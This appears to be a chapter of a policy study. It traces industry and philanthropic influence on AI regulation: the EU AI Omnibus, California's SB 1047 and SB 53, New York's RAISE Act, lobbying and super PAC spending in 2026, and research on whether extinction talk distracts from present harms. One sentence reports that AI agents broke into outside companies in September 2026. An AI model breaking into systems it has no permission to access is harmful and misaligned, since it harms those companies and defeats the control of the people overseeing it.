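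Business groups have meanwhile pressed for simpler rules. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Europe's biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reported that the heads of seven companies, including Mistral, Siemens and Airbus, had gained direct access to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. That month, four transparency groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment of its new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, because he chaired Siemens's supervisory board, according to *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

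The main change so far is the AI Omnibus, an amending law that delays many of the rules on high-risk uses. Gao reports that the rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. It also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In statements collected by the Business and Human Rights Centre, critics accuse the Commission of adopting large companies' arguments for reopening its digital laws.

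The rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission left out of its 2021 proposal, are now enforceable. Because of the delay, job applicants rejected by a biased program must wait until the end of 2027 for protections that were in that original proposal. National regulators may not be ready even then. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be its point of contact.

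## From California's safety bill to the 2026 elections

While the EU was completing the AI Act, the main American fight over frontier AI moved to California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based. Funded experts had mostly advised officials privately in Washington and London, but in California they put their names on a bill that companies openly opposed. Two years later, both sides were paying for election advertisements.

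### The sponsors of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, in February 2024. Outside groups in California can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means that they proposed it or helped to draft it, and legislative staff name them in their analyses. Nobody needs leaked drafts to establish that these groups had a hand in the text. SB 1047 had three sponsors:

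- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction.
- Encode Justice, now called Encode, is a youth group that began in 2020 by campaigning against risk-scoring algorithms in California's bail system.
- Economic Security California Action campaigns for guaranteed incomes and against monopolies.

Only the first of these came out of the network concerned with catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy's exit grant to the Center for AI Safety was large enough to last through most of the fight over SB 1047, but it went to the charity, not to the legally separate Action Fund. Wiener's interest also seems to have started before the campaign. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by a supporter, reports that he attended a series of San Francisco "salons" in 2023 where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed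 the future of AI. It credits the sponsors with much of the bill's detail.

The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) summarises the early version of the bill, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have to either rule out that it could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, or adopt safeguards, including a way to shut it down. Developers would report to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The bill's thresholds for models and computing clusters match those in Biden's order, which Encode cited in its letter of support.

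Other provisions reflected the concerns of Economic Security California Action. They required cloud companies and developers to publish uniform prices, and the state to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups. The Future of Life Institute, itself funded by private donations, warned that relying on company gifts to build CalCompute could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture".

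By June the bill had 39 registered supporters and 19 opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). At least ten of the supporters worked on catastrophic risk, and several of those, including Redwood Research and FAR AI, had Open Philanthropy grants. The supporters also included start-ups, the Latino Community Foundation and the state council of the Service Employees International Union. The opponents were all business groups, including an association of companies that supply barriers for roadworks. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress represented the large AI developers at that stage, so none of the developers is listed under its own name, and the counts are therefore a poor measure of either side's strength.

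### What the opponents changed

The California Chamber of Commerce found a flaw in the spring draft. A developer could escape most duties by showing that a model had no dangerous capabilities, but had to show this before training, when there was no model to test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint, agreed with it and removed the exemption. Every developer above the threshold would now have to comply, which the chamber had not wanted. The committee also limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer controls, which addressed a concern among people who publish open models.

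Larger changes came in August. Anthropic had written to the legislature in July offering support if Wiener amended the bill, and he accepted many of its requests. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* and Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, describe the main ones:

- Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave some of its work to an existing agency.
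- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent disaster instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it.
- False statements about compliance would no longer count as perjury.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting an existing model would have no duties.

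The amendments also removed the uniform pricing rule. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Action Fund, credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, so Anthropic was not alone in asking for changes. Even so, a matching amendment followed Anthropic's dated request within weeks, which is stronger evidence of company influence than anything available from the White House in 2023. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions between May and August, which anyone can compare.

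Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it and said frontier safety was a matter for Congress. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had sent lawmakers long letters that hardly mentioned the bill's whistleblower protections. The opponents concentrated on testing requirements and the cost to start-ups, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, also opposed it.

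CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) incorrectly claims that the bill would have required developers to guarantee that their models never caused certain harms. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), requires developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law.

Lobbying records can't show how much companies spent on the fight over SB 1047, because companies list the bills they lobbied on without dividing the money among them. CalMatters (2025) found that Google spent more on lobbying California in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined. LAist connects that spending with bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news, which ended in a deal between Google and the state.

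### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill in late August by 48 votes to 16, though Senator Scott Wiener's office first announced 49 to 15. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the public could get a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

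The Chamber of Commerce had made the last point in its letter to the Assembly. IBM and the European Commission had taken the same view earlier, so Newsom's agreement with the chamber is poor evidence that it persuaded him. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener complained more narrowly that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while there was time to act on them.

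Newsom rejected two of the opponents' other arguments, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. The sponsors had lost their bill, but the governor of the state where most frontier developers worked had accepted that the problem needed a remedy.

### From the governor's experts to SB 53

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that, on the day of the veto, Newsom announced he had enlisted outside experts to help the state write rules. The experts leading the work were the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her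 start-up, World Labs. Her conflict of interest was as direct as those that critics had found among advisers to the British Taskforce.

In their final report, published in June 2025, the experts nevertheless reached conclusions that an investor opposed to regulation would not have wanted. They wrote that evidence of dangerous capabilities had grown since the veto, and recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and allow outside evaluation. They advised against setting thresholds by compute alone.

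Wiener had introduced a modest successor, SB 53, in January 2025, with whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute. In July he added disclosure and incident-reporting requirements, in line with the experts' advice. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the earlier bill, sponsored this one too. The Secure AI Project, a new safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor, and Calvin had by then moved to Encode.

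Opponents again won late amendments, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Encode said the governor's office had helped shape the final text, CalMatters reported in *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. The Assembly passed it 45 to 7, according to the floor analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

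| Element | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |
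| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, mainly for staff who work on safety |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Yes | No |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, 30 per cent for repeats | $1 million per violation |
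| CalCompute | Yes, if funded | Yes, if funded |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but almost none of the provisions that would have let the state stop developers. Everything in the right-hand column had some forerunner in the bill Newsom vetoed, so the experts did not supply the ideas, but their report probably gave him his own basis for accepting them. Newsom had objected to regulating models by size, yet he signed SB 53 with the same 10^26 threshold, which suggests that liability and the power to block a release had troubled him more.

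In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Like California's governor, she accepted disclosure rules but not a ban. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

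### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. It received more than 10,000 comments, over 60 times as many as the White House had received in 2016. Individuals sent most of them, and many objected to companies training models on copyrighted work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz replied, as did CSET, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

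The companies asked for different things. OpenAI wanted federal relief from state AI laws and a right to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic asked the government to test models for threats to national security and to tighten export controls on chips.

The plan, published in July 2025, was mainly about building data centres faster and removing regulation, but it kept several priorities of the network working on catastrophic risk. Officials would test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and would fund research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. Institutions that received federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, much as Jeff Alstott had recommended to the Senate in 2023.

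Concerns about discrimination fared worse. The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk-management framework. It did not address copyright, the subject of many of the comments. The remaining risks were those that officials could treat as national security threats, as in the strongest part of Biden's order. Two opposed administrations chose these risks, so the national security framing probably mattered more than access to any one White House.

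State laws remained in dispute. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and others wanted a single national standard, and Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, as the California legislature was finishing SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted documents from him and from Encode, including private messages about SB 53 with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed at least six other non-profits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

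OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk, who was trying to stop its conversion into a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had begun opposing the conversion soon after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was co-ordinating their opposition. Encode and the Midas Project replied that Musk did not fund them.

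The question about funding was fair, and critics of Open Philanthropy had asked much the same about Horizon's fellows. It had some basis in the case of the Future of Life Institute, since Musk had been an early donor. The demand for messages about SB 53 is harder to defend, because a state safety bill had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics, which Kwon denied. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that it did not look good. Answering a subpoena costs a group with a handful of staff far more, relative to its size, than it costs OpenAI.

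### The money in the 2026 elections

By then both sides were preparing for the November 2026 congressional elections. They used super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not co-ordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, while politically active non-profits usually do not have to.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports light AI regulation and a single set of national rules, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, partly in pledges. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also large donors. Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt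 inside OpenAI, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, began a few months later as a counterweight. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Dario Amodei's donation in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave at least $20 million to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition restricts how Anthropic's money can be spent, but the gift may free other donors' money for campaigns.

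The published totals range from $48 million to more than $180 million. The largest comes from *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign-finance law. For comparison, the table includes a figure for ordinary lobbying from Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

| Total | Source | What it counts |
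|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits, including money not yet spent; OpenAI's and Anthropic's camps together |
| $79 million | Tech Influence Watch, quoted by Stan | Spending by AI super PACs of both camps on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries only |
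| $48 million | Curi | Spending by safety groups and individual donors on candidates who favour regulation, up to mid-October |
| Almost $130 million | Bloomberg Government | Payments to federal lobbyists for AI work in 2025; not election money |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count some spending more than once. Public First's primary spending probably falls within all three. The $180 million does not measure only the industry's campaign against regulation, because it includes money from Anthropic, which funded the other side. The count of House and Senate seats excludes the state races targeted by Meta's super PACs.

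The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores was running for Congress. Leading the Future made him its first target because of the RAISE Act and spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. These figures, from Stan, total about $23 million, but Sledge gives $21.3 million for the same two networks. Both rely on spending reports, and their totals may differ because of rounding, later filings or different treatment of affiliated groups.

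Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have helped defeat an author of a safety law, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. The safety camp spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future on the losing side.

AI money became a liability after that. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million that autumn, mostly on safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham, whom her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called "Data Center Darline", lost the election. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

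Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the evidence for this is thin. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. Voters' opposition to data centres was clearer, since they rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but those votes were more about electricity, water and land than frontier models.

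Fear of industry money also brought in new donors. Curi reports that Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, began giving because he did not want AI companies to do what the crypto industry did in 2024, when its spending made candidates afraid to support regulation. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million. Some Democrats complained that the group's attacks on members of their own party could help Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI.

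### The campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis called for slower development. President Trump and his allies responded by attacking effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) describes the first days of that response. Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a "hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to effective altruism.

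A memo by a Trump political adviser soon circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that the adviser named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and pointed out that the husband of his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety. Her husband is Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy. The adviser also listed beliefs likely to offend conservatives, on subjects from abortion to rights for "digital minds", but did not tie them to Amodei.

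Anthropic had been keeping its distance from effective altruism for some time. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother Dario has denied being a member. The company still has ties to the movement through Dario's past advice to Open Philanthropy and through Moskovitz's and Tallinn's investments. Coefficient Giving, whose resources now depend partly on Anthropic's value, still pays for much of the work on AI safety. But the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the movement, not Dario Amodei, and a conspiracy of effective altruists would not explain why Altman and Musk gave the same warning.

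Critics quoted in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) saw the campaign as a way to discredit public worry about AI before it led to legislation. If that was its aim, it had little visible success. A *Politico* poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, although a single poll cannot show whether the attacks changed that figure.

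The evidence that industry money was behind the attacks is circumstantial. The Campaign Legal Center documents large gifts from the AI industry to Trump's inauguration, and the Brockmans gave $25 million to his main super PAC in 2025. Trump's position also matched that of Leading the Future, whose donors stood to gain if Congress left AI alone. But no published payment connects any of these donors with the memo or the Pentagon's posts. The donors' companies were also divided, since Altman was asking for a slowdown while his company's president was financing the other side. The administration also had its own reasons. It had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year, was worried about China, and feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market. As with the grants behind Horizon's fellows, these gifts do not prove who directed the campaign.

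### Humanity AI

Groups that work on present harms hardly appear in the election totals. Their money comes mostly from private foundations, which US law bars from supporting or opposing candidates. Their funding has still grown. In October 2025 ten foundations, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network and including Ford, Mellon and Mozilla, announced a coalition named Humanity AI. They promised $500 million over five years for work on AI in democracy, education, culture, employment and security, two and a half times what a similar group pledged in London in 2023.

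The promise may include grants that some of these foundations would have made anyway, and it covers far more than policy, including schools and the arts. Spread evenly, it comes to $100 million a year, more than the AI super PACs on both sides spent on House and Senate races in the whole 2026 cycle.

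## How much difference the networks made

Spending totals show how hard a group tried to influence policy, but whether it succeeded is harder to measure. Several researchers have studied influence over AI policy across many organisations, using consultation comments, interviews, lobbying reports and survey experiments. Each method covers a different part of the process between a donation and a law.

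### Evidence in consultation comments

Tran and colleagues found that companies supplied less evidence than most other commenters in US consultations. They used a language model to extract citations from 2,664 comments in 40 federal dockets and checked it against about 100 hand-marked comments. They then estimated how many citations each type of commenter would include in a comment of the same length. University comments had 2.4 times as many citations as business comments, and civil-society comments had 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses, so companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

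Of 779 commenters, 56 per cent cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 accounted for 54.8 per cent of all self-citations. Only ten of those 38 were businesses; the rest were 13 civil-society groups, nine universities and six trade associations. The study treats a citation between two grantees of the same funder, such as Open Philanthropy or Ford, as outside evidence, so this count would miss citations within a funded network.

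The figures measure the supply of evidence, not its effect on officials. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments. Heavy citation may even be a sign of weakness, since a group that cannot get a meeting must rely on its written comment. The earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues is mixed. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, while computational studies of large numbers of comments found at best a weak link between what commenters asked for and what agencies did.

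*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined what governments in three countries did with citizens' comments on AI. The US consultation, which Biden's 2023 order required, concerned openly published model weights and drew 326 comments, about three-quarters of them from individuals. Australia received 510 submissions and Colombia 73. Colombia's ministry published its final AI roadmap six days after comments closed and kept the draft's structure and content. American officials said they had listened, but did not show how the comments had affected their report. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments had been responsive.

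That verdict seems harsh on Australia, which published a response linking concerns in the submissions to planned measures and set up a temporary expert group. The method would also miss any comment that changed an official's mind without being publicly acknowledged. Still, if open consultations have so little visible effect, private meetings, staff posts and personal connections probably matter more, and the funded networks had all three.

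### What policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts about how companies influence US policy. The experts were current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank staff and foundation grantmakers, interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Agenda-setting came up as an important channel in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, and influence over academic research in ten.

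According to interviewees, companies set the policy agenda in several ways. They hold workshops where they suggest to officials which harms matter most. They draw attention to text and image generation and away from military or police uses. They also publish their own safety practices, which officials then use as a starting point for regulation. Documents support the last of these, because parts of the companies' July 2023 commitments reappeared in Biden's executive order three months later.

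Most of the experts did not believe that companies had captured US policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which Ted Cruz and some other critics of the safety network feared. Whether capture has occurred depends on what the public interest is, and the experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

The figure of 15 out of 17 shows that most of the experts believed companies set the agenda, but it doesn't show how much they did so. The interviewer had also given each expert a list of possible channels that included agenda-setting. The interviews covered only industry, so they cannot show whether companies set the agenda more than foundations did. Kevin Wei, who conducted them, was a fellow at RAND, which had used Open Philanthropy money for training in technology policy. That connection may help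 explain why nobody asked the same questions about foundations, though it doesn't discredit the answers.

A larger study of companies has a similar gap. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers at four universities searched news articles about major AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture. Press reports are a good source of examples, but journalists write more about famous companies than obscure ones, and more about conflict than about quiet briefings that worked.

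### Lobbying in 2023 and 2024

Lobbying reports cover more organisations and give exact sums. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) reports that the number of organisations lobbying the US government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, reports a rise from 272 to 566 because it also counts related subjects such as self-driving cars and facial recognition.

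Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 AI lobbyists in 2023, but it counted each person once per client, and the number of individuals was 2,136. Counting the same way, corporations and their trade groups hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists and trade unions about 2 per cent. The number lobbying the White House on AI grew from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth. Public Citizen links part of that growth to Biden's order, which gave agencies many new tasks, so some of the lobbying was a response to policy and cannot have caused it.

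The table shows companies' federal lobbying spending on all subjects, in millions of dollars. The last row comes from TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) and the others from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

| Company | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 |
| Amazon | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Google | 12.0 | 12.1 |
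| Microsoft | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere together | 0.61 | 2.71 |

Safety and public-interest groups spent far less. *Time* reported that in 2023 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $80,000 on lobbying and the Mozilla Foundation $120,000. Meta's total was about 240 times the Action Fund's, though Meta was also lobbying on children's safety, privacy and many other issues. The Center for AI Policy, another group concerned with catastrophic risk, spent about $400,000 between December 2023 and the end of 2024, judging by reports compiled by Legis1. The Action Fund grew quickly, but even its total expenses for 2024, which Siviq puts at $2.4 million, were a tenth of what Meta spent on lobbying.

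These totals make the catastrophic-risk network look smaller than it was, because most of its work does not count as lobbying under US law. In 2023 Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million and Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million. Together these grants exceeded Meta's lobbying spending that year, although much of the money was for later years or for work unrelated to AI legislation. The totals also leave out companies' spending on policy research and academic grants. One can safely conclude only that companies dominated registered lobbying, while foundations put their money into people and research.

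The two sides also used similar methods. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, the chief lobbyist of a software trade group called educating lawmakers "the primary thing that we do". Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said this builds trust because the lobbyist isn't asking for a vote on any bill. If he is right, some of the most effective lobbying involves no position on a bill that researchers could compare with the final text.

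### Did catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

Many critics, including Timnit Gebru and the editors of *Nature*, argued in 2023 that talk of extinction was distracting people from harms AI was already causing. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee gave policymakers the same warning but did not rule out a catastrophe. Any such distraction could have affected public opinion, officials' time or the laws themselves, and the evidence differs for each.

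Public opinion is the best studied. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

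In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas a distraction would have lowered it. One result from the second experiment did point towards distraction, as people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms from AI were more likely than existential ones.

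The experiments are good evidence against a simple effect on individuals. But five headlines are far less exposure than months of news coverage, and the participants were people who take surveys online, not the people who decide what a ministry works on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, similarly concludes that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

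Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the claim about institutions by breaking it into premises. As they reconstruct it, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards the future.
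- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

The argument then needs a second premise, that these effects distract from present harms.

They found little support for either premise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives had power in Washington long before anyone there discussed extinction. On legislation, they noted that Biden's order had sections on bias, fraud and jobs, and that Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047. They also argued that attention is not always fixed, since concern about one danger of AI may lead people to look for others. They accepted that some trade-offs are possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might prioritize cleaning training data, which would do little to prevent a loss of control.

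Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. The analysis is weakest in its evidence about laws. Newsom's deepfake bills show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but the distraction argument is that they would have done more without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also excuse the British summit's focus by saying that international meetings naturally deal with global problems. The unions and rights groups that protested before Bletchley Park would reply that discrimination and job losses are global problems too.

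There is less evidence on how officials spent their time. Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine forums to catastrophic risk and others to workers, elections, privacy and copyright. At Bletchley Park, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, sudden advances or loss of control. Crowding out is therefore more plausible in Britain, where the prime minister took a personal interest in one subject, than in Congress. But the programmes of a few meetings give little idea of how civil servants spent the rest of the year.

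Biden's order gave both kinds of risk similar space, though most of the new duties for companies concerned security. Present harms clearly lost priority in two later cases, when the EU's code of practice dropped discrimination from its compulsory list of risks and Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias. Loss of control stayed on the EU's list, which fits the distraction argument. However, pressure from companies and the Trump administration could explain why present harms lost priority, even if people worried about extinction had no influence.

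### Other causes of the shift in 2023

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the strongest rival explanation for governments' sudden interest in frontier AI. It reached all three governments at once, and without it there would probably have been no summit and no executive order on frontier models in 2023. But the British white paper, published four months after the release, still mentioned existential risk only in passing, so something else must have changed ministers' minds between March and June. ChatGPT also raised many other concerns, from cheating in exams to copyright, and its release does not explain why officials ranked loss of control near the top.

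Warnings from scientists help to explain that choice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had a standing that funding could not give a think tank, and Hinton spoke out independently. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the funded groups, because the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety gave scientists short statements to sign and gave newspapers the names of those who signed. Without the Center for AI Safety, Rishi Sunak could not have quoted a one-sentence statement signed by both the leading scientists and the heads of the leading companies.

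Public opinion explains less of governments' focus on weapons and loss of control. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 Ipsos survey in which 66 per cent of people expected AI to change their lives dramatically within three to five years, up from 60 per cent a year earlier. In another 2023 survey, by the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, of 24,000 people in 21 countries, the public's concerns included jobs, human autonomy, democracy and human rights. Those concerns would have given governments reason to act on AI, but not to single out weapons and loss of control.

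Competition with China mattered most in the United States. It had already motivated the chip controls of October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and it helps to explain why both Biden and Trump treated frontier models as a security matter. It also worked against regulation. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly urged policymakers to avoid rules so that America could win an "AI arms race". Rivalry with China therefore helped some of the safety network's proposals, such as export controls and tests for weapons risks, and hurt others, such as licences.

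### Britain, the United States and the EU compared

Each row of the table is one of the five steps from money to law.

| Step | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor gave money | Yes: Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety and Alignment Research Center | Yes: Open Philanthropy to CSET, RAND and Horizon; Ford, MacArthur and others to present-harms groups | Yes: Vitalik Buterin to the Future of Life Institute; companies paid their own lobbyists |
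| The recipient gained access | Yes: partners of the Taskforce; company heads met Sunak | Yes: fellows, witnesses and former colleagues in the White House | Yes: seats on the expert group, meetings with lawmakers, a part in drafting the code |
| The recipient delivered advice | Partly documented: letters are public, private briefings are not | Yes, though RAND's drafts for the White House remain unpublished | Yes: draft articles from the Future of Life Institute, a lobbying paper from OpenAI |
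| The advice appears in an official text | Yes: Sunak quoted the statement on extinction | Yes: self-replication tests and the Blueprint's safeguards | Yes: duties for model developers, and a list of risks taken largely from the G7 |
| The text would have differed without the advice | Not shown | Close to shown for California's SB 1047; not shown for Biden's order | Not shown |

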